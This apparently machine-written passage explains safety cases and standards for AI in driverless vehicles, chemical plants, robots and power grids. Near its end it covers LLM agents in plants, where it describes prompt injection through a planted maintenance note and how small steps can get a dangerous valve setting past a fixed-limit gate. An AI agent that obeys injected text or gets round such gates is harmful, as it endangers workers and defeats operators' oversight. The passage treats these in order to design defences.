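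Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. They put the main claim at the top and split it into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support each one.

### A pedestrian detector, from the vehicle down

Suppose a town wants a driverless shuttle that runs at up to 30 km/h on a fixed route in daylight. The developer claims that the shuttle will have fewer than one avoidable collision with a pedestrian per million hours. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A neural network detects pedestrians in camera images, and a runtime monitor raises an alarm if the lidar measures a solid object in the path that the network has not reported. The alarm triggers the fallback, an emergency stop through a separate brake channel. The shuttle meets a pedestrian in its path twice an hour. A "miss" means detecting a pedestrian too late to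 stop.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the pedestrians on the route | 60,000 labelled encounters, sorted by light, weather, clothing and posture | Next year's pedestrians resemble this year's |
| The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 | 30,000 test encounters without a miss | The encounters are independent |
| The monitor misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 | 3,000 track tests without a miss | It does as well on pedestrians the detector misses |
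| The emergency stop fails at most once in 10,000 alarms | 30,000 bench tests without a failure | The operator maintains the brakes |

For a collision, the detector has to miss the pedestrian, and then either the monitor misses her too or the emergency stop fails. The rate is

2 × 10⁻⁴ × (10⁻³ + 10⁻⁴) = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or about once in 4.5 million hours, comfortably better than the claim.

The weakest part of the safety case is its assumption about the monitor. The track tests used ordinary pedestrians, whom the detector would have found anyway. The monitor matters only for pedestrians the detector misses, and these, such as a small child half hidden by a hedge, may be harder for lidar to detect too. If the monitor misses 5 percent of them, the shuttle hits someone about once in 100,000 hours, ten times as often as the developer claims.

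The developer can't tell from its own results how often the monitor misses pedestrians the detector has missed, because the detector missed nobody in 30,000 encounters. Leaving the brakes aside, the main claim holds only if the monitor misses at most 0.5 percent of those pedestrians. By the rule of three, showing this takes 600 detector misses, with the monitor catching every one. At one detector miss in 10,000 encounters and two encounters an hour, collecting them would take 3 million hours, as long as testing the whole shuttle directly. Butler and Finelli's objection to testing redundant programs separately applies equally here.

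The developer could stage hard encounters on a track, but the safety argument would then depend on how closely those encounters resemble the real misses. It could also change the design to limit speed to 15 km/h. This would cut the braking distance to a quarter, so many late detections would no longer be misses.

Suppose a log from the trial shows that the detector lost track of a man on crutches for a full second, too long for the shuttle to stop. If this counts as one miss in 30,000 encounters, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300, and the claim about the detector no longer holds. An honest developer would weaken the claim, or change the detector and test it again, rather than decide that crutches are outside the operational design domain (ODD).

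### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a detector for stop signs:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers start from the vehicle's hazards and work out what the component has to contribute. The detector must find a stop sign on the planned path in 95 percent of frames within 80 m, report a sign that doesn't exist in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.
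2. **Requirements.** They translate this into something developers can train for. Here it is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes. The detector must reach it across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign.
3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example's images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. It also has too little heavy rain and adds synthetic images.
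4. **Learning.** Developers log each choice of model and training method with the reason for it. From the candidates that pass internal tests, they pick one with a good trade-off between missed and false signs.
5. **Verification.** Testing is independent of development and uses separate data that over-represent difficult cases. The team also measures how much fog it takes to push the score below 0.90.
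6. **Deployment.** The vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that rounds the network's weights, so the team repeats the verification on that computer. It also plans how to notice when an assumption stops being true.

After a failure at any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. If fog causes a failure in stage 5, for example, they may need to revise the requirements and collect more foggy images.

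The translation from stage 1 to stage 2 needs the most scrutiny. One average score can hide a failure on one of the three original requirements, and Paterson and colleagues say that the team must show it doesn't. The original requirements may also be inadequate. If the 95 percent is an average over all frames, a detector that finds 19 of 20 signs in every frame but always misses the same one would pass. The limit on false signs is adequate only if the vehicle waits for several frames before it stops, as with a monitor's false alarms.

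Covering every combination of conditions takes a lot of images. The example's six conditions have three or four settings each, which makes 1,728 combinations, though some can't occur. At 100 images each, that comes to about 170,000 images, before anyone varies the road or the background.

Markus Borg and colleagues published a full AMLAS case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator, within a deliberately narrow ODD. Others have applied the method to wildfire alerts and medical software. One medical project covered a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. After deployment, staff found that the tool could classify a sample correctly but mark only part of the diseased tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. These projects show that teams can follow the method, but not that it makes components safer. Paterson and colleagues, who designed it, are still evaluating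 its effectiveness. They designed it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, and they leave open how to define precise measures for safety requirements.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

AMLAS is a research method, and its use is voluntary. For cars, its nearest industry counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, so it covers both functional insufficiencies and malfunctions. It also describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a safety argument. It doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail or give specific guidance on AI tools that help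 engineers write software.

ISO can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard and with less agreement. ISO lists the 2024 edition as current but marks it "to be revised", so developers who build a safety case on it now should expect to update their references.

UL 4600, a US standard published in 2020 and since revised, covers the whole automated vehicle. Koopman led the writing of the first draft. The standard requires developers to write a safety case but doesn't set a crash rate or braking distance. Developers also have to work through long lists of things they may have forgotten, such as what happens when a road worker sprays paint on a sensor. For some items, they may instead explain in writing why the item doesn't apply. They have to obtain an independent assessment and define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show, once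 the vehicle is in service, that a particular claim in the safety case is false.

The two documents complement each other reasonably well. In the shuttle example, ISO/PAS 8800 would help the developer build its argument about the detector and its data, while UL 4600 would require it to consider maintenance, passengers and the operator's staff as well.

### What the UN forum adopted

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both make the safety case part of vehicle regulation. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

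Both texts require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning the responsibilities and procedures a company uses to find and control risks from design to retirement. Auditors must check this system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case arguing that the automated driving system (ADS) poses no unreasonable risk. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the rules. An authority that doubts the safety case may require demonstrations, audits or further tests. Other provisions cover fallback, recording and reporting.

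An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than matching average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, but the standard has no numerical threshold. Proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would let manufacturers choose how to apply the standard, as long as they explain their choice, and would not presume that any approach is better than another. One company could compare its cars with crash statistics for sober drivers, while another could use a mathematical model of a driver.

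UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for lane-keeping on motorways, contains such a model. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and reaches full braking of about 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds. If the other car is 20 km/h slower, this driver needs a gap of about 10 m to avoid a collision. An automated car must avoid a crash when the gap is 12 m, but not at 8 m, where the model driver would also crash. The model is clear and easy to test, but it covers only what a driver does after the danger appears. A careful driver might notice the other car edging sideways and slow down earlier.

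Some of the text still needs correcting. In September 2026 the UK found requirements in Regulation 185 without matching assessment provisions, and vice versa, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN forum has set up a workshop where authorities can compare how they apply the rules. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international federation of motoring clubs, describes the rules as a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

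### Two texts with different legal force

The forum adopted two texts because countries use two different systems for admitting cars to the market. In the EU, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve each vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Regulation 185 was written for these countries, which recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement. In the US and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Those two countries and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which produces global technical regulations (GTRs) such as GTR 26. A GTR binds manufacturers in a country only after that country writes it into its own law.

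Regulations under the 1958 agreement are legally binding, as Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* says, but only for the countries that apply them. The United Nations depositary notice quotes the rule that a country may reject a regulation or decline to apply it from the start. EU law can adopt a UN regulation either as a requirement or as an alternative to the EU's own rules, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) explains. Mondaq expects compliance with Regulation 185 to become a condition for selling autonomous vehicles in the EU, but it may instead become one of two routes to approval.

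Under the depositary notice, Regulation 185 enters into force at the end of January 2027, when the objection period ends, unless too many parties object. Other accounts vary. UN News reported in June that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) expected implementation around late 2026 or early 2027, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. GTR 26 has no objection period because the vote itself establishes it, but it has no effect in a country until that country acts.

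### The US position and the EU AI Act

The US co-sponsored GTR 26 but does not require federal approval of automated cars before sale, and the vote in June did not change that. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run for at least a year. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and roadworks. A manufacturer could ignore the guidance and still sell cars, although NHTSA can order a recall if a car proves defective, and states such as California can refuse permission to drive without a person on board.

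The EU's AI Act adds little that applies directly to cars. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk AI for the systems the Act does cover. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as safety components in electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

The Act's original 2024 text treated machinery differently from cars. It applied directly to a learned safety component if the machine needed an outside assessment, so machine builders have to check the amended product list as well as the new dates. Separately, the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside assessment for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

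### When an update reopens the case

If the shuttle's developer retrains the detector to recognise people on crutches, the bench tests of the brakes still count, but the 30,000 clean encounters do not, because they were recorded with the old weights. The old assumptions about which pedestrians both the detector and the monitor miss also no longer hold. If the monitor also used the network's internal features, the developer would have to recalibrate it. A safety case shows which claims are affected by the change because it links each claim to its evidence.

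Such a check might have caught Waymo's school bus fault, which arose when an old rule about giving way received new predictions. An engineer who traced every claim that relied on the earlier predictions would have had a reason to retest how the cars respond to school buses.

Repeated testing on the same verification data makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If a developer tests 20 inadequate versions, each with a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The developer therefore needs fresh data from time to time, and the testers should reveal as little as possible about the cases they use.

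Where authorities approve vehicles before sale, UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates. The manufacturer must assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, get the approval extended before installing the update. This is easy to assess for a bug fix in the radio but difficult for a retrained driving network. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the thresholds for updates under the ADS rules were still listed as future work in May 2026. Mondaq lists a ban on self-modifying AI among the new requirements, so a car may not bypass the assessment by retraining itself on the road.

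In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities should audit how a manufacturer manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that individual model updates would not need new approval. This would let a company fix a dangerous fault quickly. But an audited process can still produce a bad network, and an authority that never examines the new version would find the fault only after vehicles were using it on the road. A reasonable compromise would be to decide whether an update needs new approval based on which safety claims it affects. For example, retraining that undermines the evidence that a vehicle stops for pedestrians would need new approval, however few lines of code had changed.

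### The Nimrod inquiry

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The safety case that BAE Systems had completed for the aircraft the year before should have exposed the danger of fuel near a hot air duct, but it rated the relevant fire hazard as improbable. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

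This story illustrates all the objections that critics raise to safety cases. Nancy Leveson warns of confirmation bias, because engineers who are asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could be dangerous. Safety cases can also become thousands of pages that satisfy a contract but that nobody uses to make a decision. Another objection is that the manufacturer usually writes the case, chooses the benchmark and runs the tests.

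Independent assessment, the usual safeguard, failed for the Nimrod. The Ministry of Defence had hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. An assessor therefore needs time, access to the raw results and the power to withhold approval, as well as a separate employer. A UK proposal to approve an ADS as a unit that a supplier could sell to several carmakers raises a related problem. One audit would cover many vehicle models, but the supplier might withhold information from the companies that install the system.

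Writing doubts into the safety case is a better way to counter confirmation bias. Reviewers list the reasons why each claim might be false, and the developer has to remove each doubt with evidence or leave it listed as open. A case with no open doubts deserves suspicion. For the shuttle, the doubt that "the monitor may miss the same pedestrians as the detector" would stay open, and the town could decide whether to accept it, perhaps with a safety attendant on board for the first year.

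Performance indicators test the safety case's claims once the system is in service. Suppose the town's 20 shuttles run ten hours a day and together encounter pedestrians 400 times daily. If the detector misses 1 in 10,000, as claimed, the monitor should catch about one miss every 25 days. Four catches in 25 days would have only a 2 percent chance if the claim were true, so the developer should reopen the claim. But the indicator can't count pedestrians whom both the detector and the monitor miss, and those shared misses were the weakest part of the case.

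The European Commission tested several indicators of danger on recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With a score of 0.883, a random crash would rate as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. That is useful for finding events to review, but it doesn't establish that a fleet with better readings on these indicators will have fewer crashes.

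### What fixed tests do better

Fixed pass-or-fail tests avoid several of these problems. Every manufacturer faces the same test, an outsider can repeat it, and a clever argument can't change the result. A small regulator can run a braking test more easily than it can judge a long argument about training data. Fixed tests also give small companies a clear target, whereas safety cases may favor companies that can afford the best writers.

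The weakness of published test scenarios is that manufacturers know them in advance. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it. If developers keep training a learned component on the published scenarios, it could also perform better in the test than in use, even if nobody intends to cheat. A fixed list also omits cases that nobody thought of, such as a reflective blanket or a man on crutches.

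Regulators use both safety cases and prescribed tests. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles add safety documentation to performance tests because, according to the Commission in EUR-Lex, these systems are complex. China told the UN forum's working group that its national rules build on the draft GTR and add further, more detailed provisions. For vehicle stability, the working group moved away from safety cases. In January 2026 it agreed to remove a draft provision that would have let manufacturers use the ADS safety case to demonstrate stability under two existing regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Screening for ADS vehicles* (2026). Engineers understand skidding well enough to specify a test for it, but nobody can yet specify a test for whether a vehicle will recognise every pedestrian.

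Tests are also the quickest way to catch a bad safety case. If the case includes a claim that the shuttle stops for a dummy on crutches at 30 km/h, and the shuttle hits the dummy in the regulator's test, that one run is enough to reject the case. However, twenty runs on a track can't confirm that the shuttle hits a pedestrian less than once in a million hours.

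## Factories, process plants and power systems

Engineers can test a vehicle on a closed track, but they have to test a distillation column where it operates. They can open and close its safety valves during maintenance, but they can't let flammable liquid overheat to find out whether a learned component would detect the problem in time.

Fixed installations also produce evidence more slowly than fleets. Waymo's cars share their software, so a mile driven by one is evidence about all of them. Two distillation columns that make the same product may have different pipes, sensors and raw materials, so a network trained on one may not work on the other. Much of the equipment is decades old. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, warns that many plants rely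 on older devices without standard data formats. (Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment.)

A well-run plant has years of readings from normal operation but perhaps none from the minutes before an explosion. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, allows for this. In its example of a network used to detect early signs of trouble, the lowest of three quality levels requires thorough data on normal states but none on abnormal ones. This is realistic, but data on normal states alone can't show how many dangerous states the network would miss.

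Stopping a plant is expensive and can be dangerous. A nuclear reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat still gives off about 200 MW just after the chain reaction stops, so its cooling has to keep working. A chemical plant has to start up again after a stop, which takes it through temperatures and liquid levels it rarely reaches otherwise. In 2005, workers restarting a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled it, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. The level gauge showed less than 3 m and falling when the liquid was at about 48 m, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound.

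### Layers of protection

Process engineers assume that every safeguard will sometimes fail, so they install several in a row. Suppose a column could burst if steam keeps heating it after its cooling fails. The failure rates below are invented but typical in size.

| Layer | What it does | How often it fails | Events that get past it, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal control | Adjusts steam and cooling | Once in 10 years | 10⁻¹ |
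| Alarm and operator | Warns a person, who shuts off the steam | 1 time in 10 | 10⁻² |
| Safety shutdown system | Closes a separate steam valve, using its own sensor | 1 time in 100 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Relief valve | Opens under pressure and releases the vapour to a flare | 1 time in 100 | 10⁻⁶ |

The column bursts about once in a million years, although no single layer is more than 99 percent reliable. Engineers call this calculation layer of protection analysis. They can multiply the failure probabilities only if each layer works independently of the others and of the event that started the problem.

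Suppose the owner replaces the normal controller with a neural network that estimates the heat building up in the column, and uses the same estimate to trigger the alarm. When a low estimate makes the network add too much steam, it also keeps the alarm silent. The operator gets no warning and can no longer reduce the risk by a factor of ten, so the column bursts once in 100,000 years. If the estimate also triggers the shutdown system, only the relief valve is left to prevent a burst, and the rate rises to 0.1 × 0.01 a year, or once in 1,000 years.

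That is the worst case, because some control failures have other causes. If only a tenth of them come from a wrong estimate, the alarm still works for the rest, and the number of events that get past the operator rises from 0.01 to

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.019 per year.

The risk doubles instead of growing tenfold, but an analyst can claim this only if she knows what share of failures comes from wrong estimates. A new network has no record from which to calculate that share, so the cautious choice is to give the shared layer no credit.

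A network can also weaken a second layer without being connected to it. If operators get used to asking an AI assistant whether an alarm is genuine, the assistant has become part of the alarm layer. A controller that saves energy by running closer to the limits raises the risk by making the shutdown system act more often. If that system has to act once a year instead of once in ten years, the column bursts ten times as often, even though every safety device works as well as before.

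### The usage levels of ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, gives engineers a vocabulary for these differences. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It sorts uses into levels:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a plant |
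|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions | A network decides when to shut the column down |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but does not make its decisions | A network checks the shutdown sensors for faults |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A network helps choose the shutdown temperature |
| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | A network controls the steam, and so affects how often the shutdown system must act |
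| D | Outside the safety system and separated from it | A network schedules orders for spare parts |

B1 and B2 differ, like A1 and A2, in whether automatic decisions are possible.

The report also sorts technologies into three classes. Engineers can develop and review a Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the missing evidence. For Class III, they can't identify such methods. A small decision tree that a reviewer can read in full could be Class I, while a large network that interprets video might be Class III.

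A developer can often do more to change a component's level than its class. For example, an owner can move a large network from the shutdown system (A1) to steam control (C), with a conventional system handling shutdown. This changes the network's level but doesn't make it readable. The classes depend on the methods available, so a component could move from Class III to Class II as verification improves.

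As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. ISO/IEC registered the first part, which covers them, as a project in May 2024. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a second part with guidance on methods and architectures. The third part, with examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

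### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

A column in Yokkaichi, Japan, is among the best-documented cases of AI controlling a working plant. It purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Its owner, ENEOS Materials, was formerly part of the chemical company JSR. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could suddenly upset this balance, and conventional controllers did not maintain it.

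Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement-learning algorithm for such tasks. It learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for good results. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) reports that the algorithm learned stable control of processes such as distillation in about 30 rounds of simulation. Its early mistakes did no harm because it was trained on a simulator of the column.

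According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers next gave the model past operating data, including data from times when something had gone wrong, and examined what it would have done. They then ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. Control Global reports that for six months, operators typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system by hand. The model controlled the valves directly only after these checks. Fixed rules limited its outputs, operators could switch it off, and the existing alarms and interlocks (devices or programs that block an action or stop equipment under set conditions) stayed active. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

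From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or a substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over the following year it controlled the column while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40 percent compared with manual control. It keeps the level within 5 percent of the target, and the plant's staff want to reach 2 percent. Sakura reported in 2026 that the model had run for more than four years without causing problems.

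The plant's operators needed time to get used to the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a staff member recalls that during the first 35 days operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The AI stayed within limits known in advance, but the operators could not anticipate what it would do within them.

### How strong the evidence is

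All these results come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but Yokogawa's later account says that a new version started work after the shutdown in April 2022. Both may be true, since the old version might also have worked, but the count of running hours starts again with a new version.

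The nearest thing to an outside check is an assessment that Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency publishes with the ministries' guidelines. The safeguards it lists include limits on the model's output and independent interlocks. The assessment dates from March 2021, when operators were still meant to decide whether to use each setting, so it is evidence for the design but not for the results. It also isn't fully independent, because managers from Yokogawa and from the plant's owner had sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

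Even if the record is exactly as the companies describe it, four years is at most about 35,000 hours. By the rule of three, the model could still fail dangerously as often as once every 11,700 hours. Showing that it meets the limit for SIL 1, the lowest integrity level, would take 300,000 hours without such a failure, or 34 years on this column. The record is good evidence that the model is useful and gives some support for letting it control the valves behind independent protection, but it could not justify removing the interlocks.

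Less detail is public about a larger case, the AI system that ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks have used to run a crude oil unit at the Kawasaki refinery since January 2024 (ENEOS, 2024). It monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at once, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world’s first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). In its assessment of an earlier design by the same companies, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency asked for the system to report when the plant enters a state outside the system's training data. This addresses the shortage of dangerous examples, provided the system recognises the unfamiliar state.

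### Industrial robots

A robot arm bolted to the floor has an easier safe state than a column, because it can usually stop. Many factories once kept people out with a fence. With speed-and-separation monitoring, a person may walk up to the robot, which slows down and stops before the person can reach it. The smallest permitted distance is roughly

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C.

The person approaches at speed v_h. The robot moves at speed v_r during the reaction time t_r, then stops in time t_s over distance d_s. C allows for measurement errors and for an arm stretched out ahead of the body.

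For example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s and a robot moves at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 m to stop. With an allowance of 0.3 m, the separation distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 m. If a neural network processes camera images and raises the reaction time to 0.3 seconds, the distance increases to 1.92 m.

A robot's laser scanner can measure the distance to an object without machine learning, but it can't tell a worker from a trolley, so the robot stops for both. A neural network could tell them apart and avoid needless stops, but a worker's safety would then depend on the network recognising them. A more defensible design never lets the network overrule the scanner but does let it slow the robot earlier than the scanner would, for instance when it predicts that someone is about to turn towards the robot.

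ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The new edition includes rules for people and robots sharing a workspace that were previously in a separate specification. It states the functional-safety requirements in more detail and covers cyberattacks that could affect safety. It uses "collaborative" to describe the application rather than the robot, because an arm that is harmless when holding a foam block is dangerous when holding a knife.

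### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe, but a humanoid robot falls without power because its motors must keep correcting its balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the emergency stop. If a rigid figure 1.7 m tall toppled over, pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). It could also land on someone 1.5 m away, who would have been outside the arm's protective distance in the example above. A limp robot would crumple and fall differently.

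A humanoid therefore has to be fail-operational (able to keep working after a fault), at least for the second or two it needs to kneel or sit down. To do that, it needs working motors, sensors and balance software, and the fault may be in one of these. Keeping people farther away would help, but it conflicts with the robot's purpose. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* points out that mobile robots stay safe by keeping their distance and stopping, while a humanoid is supposed to touch things.

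Existing standards do not fully cover self-balancing mobile robots such as humanoids. According to BSI's case for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to cover them, but it was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Until it is published, a manufacturer that sells humanoids to factories has to make its own argument for what counts as a safe stop.

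### Self-evolving safety functions in EU law

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for six categories of product. According to the European Parliament's summary, two of them concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such a function built in. A camera that learns to recognise hands near a blade and stops the motor could fall into either. A network that only plans how a robot grips a box would not, as long as conventional equipment provides the safety function.

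Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term may cover only models that keep learning in service, or it may also cover the far more common models that learn during development and are then frozen. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* interprets the wording as covering AI-based machine-safety systems in general.

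The narrow reading is closer to the wording, because a frozen network's behaviour does not evolve. But a frozen network can fail to detect an unusual glove just as easily as one that is still learning, so the broad reading better reflects the danger. A machine builder would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading without first asking an assessor.

The regulation also requires software-based safety systems for machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months.

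### Electricity grids and nuclear plants

Switching off a power grid does not make it safe, because a blackout endangers people who depend on lifts, traffic lights or medical equipment. Grid operators therefore plan for equipment to fail. In North America, mandatory reliability standards require them to keep the system stable after the loss of a major line or generator, regardless of the advisory software they use.

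This rule gives engineers a way to check a learned component. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 500 MW. A neural network that minimises cost might recommend sending 800 MW, 400 on each line. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 800 MW and overloads. A conventional calculation can simulate the loss of each line in turn and reject any plan that sends more than 500 MW in total, without examining how the neural network reached it. The check depends on correct data about which lines are in service.

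Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI instead of writing separate technical rules. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, asked companies for proportionate controls in its May 2025 guidance on AI but added no new obligations.

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the US, the UK and Canada published a joint paper on AI that takes established nuclear safety practice as its starting point. The regulators expect stronger safeguards when a failure would have more serious consequences or when the AI decides more by itself. A tool that searches maintenance records would therefore face modest requirements, while a neural network that could stop a reactor's cooling pumps would need evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce for a large network.

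### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

The guidance from CISA and its partners, published on 3 December 2025, is voluntary and covers all critical infrastructure. It advises operators to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop;
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control;
- send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection into the control network;
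- log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

The first of these is hard to reconcile with the Yokkaichi column, where people only monitor the model. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. But requiring a person to approve every valve movement would remove much of the benefit of automation, and that person might soon approve them all without looking. Independent interlocks protect against fast failures better than a tired supervisor does, while a person is more likely to notice a slow failure that stays within the interlocks' limits.

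Returning to manual control also gets harder with time. The operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust the column every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year between them. After four years of automatic control, a new operator may have had almost no practice. CISA lists this loss of skill among the risks and recommends training, which for this column would mean regular practice on the simulator or periods with the AI switched off.

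### Language-model agents in plants

Most AI in plant control makes predictions, such as estimating a temperature or forecasting a breakdown. CISA notes that large language models (LLMs) typically work in the business layer, on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partner agencies state that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. Developers also usually build randomness into LLM output, so the same readings may lead to different advice.

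Known uses of generative AI in plants are modest. In 2024 the owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California announced a tool that uses generative AI to help staff search technical documents. A wrong summary could mislead an engineer, but the engineer can check it against the original document.

Researchers are letting LLM agents, which can take actions as well as write text, control simulated or small-scale processes. *Leveraging LLM agents and digital twins for fault handling in process plants* (2025) describes agents that propose a response to a fault, such as a clogged pipe, and first test it on a simulated copy of the equipment. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) places an auditable gate between the agent and the process, an idea related to the Simplex architecture.

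A gate of this kind has to predict the state of the column after each change, as the switching logic did for the tank, and the prediction has to come from something other than the agent. Fixed limits alone can let a dangerous setting through. Suppose the gate allows a steam valve to be between 30 and 60 percent open and to move by at most 2 percentage points a minute. It would block a request for 75 percent, but an agent could still move the valve from 30 to 60 percent in 15 minutes through requests that all pass, even on a day when weak cooling makes 60 percent dangerous.

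In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides a command in text that an agent will read, such as a maintenance note, and the agent might act on it as if an operator had given it. A gate that checks only the resulting valve position gives the same protection whether the agent was mistaken or manipulated. An investigator needs to know which happened, so the log has to include the text the agent read as well as the command it sent.

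## Aircraft, trains and ships

A vehicle keeps moving while its software selects a response, whereas a valve in a plant stays where it is when a gate rejects an AI agent's command. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, a train needs a long distance to stop, and a ship without power may drift onto rocks. Engineers in each domain therefore have to determine what the vehicle can still do when the output of its learned component cannot be trusted.

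### An aircraft that loses sight of the runway

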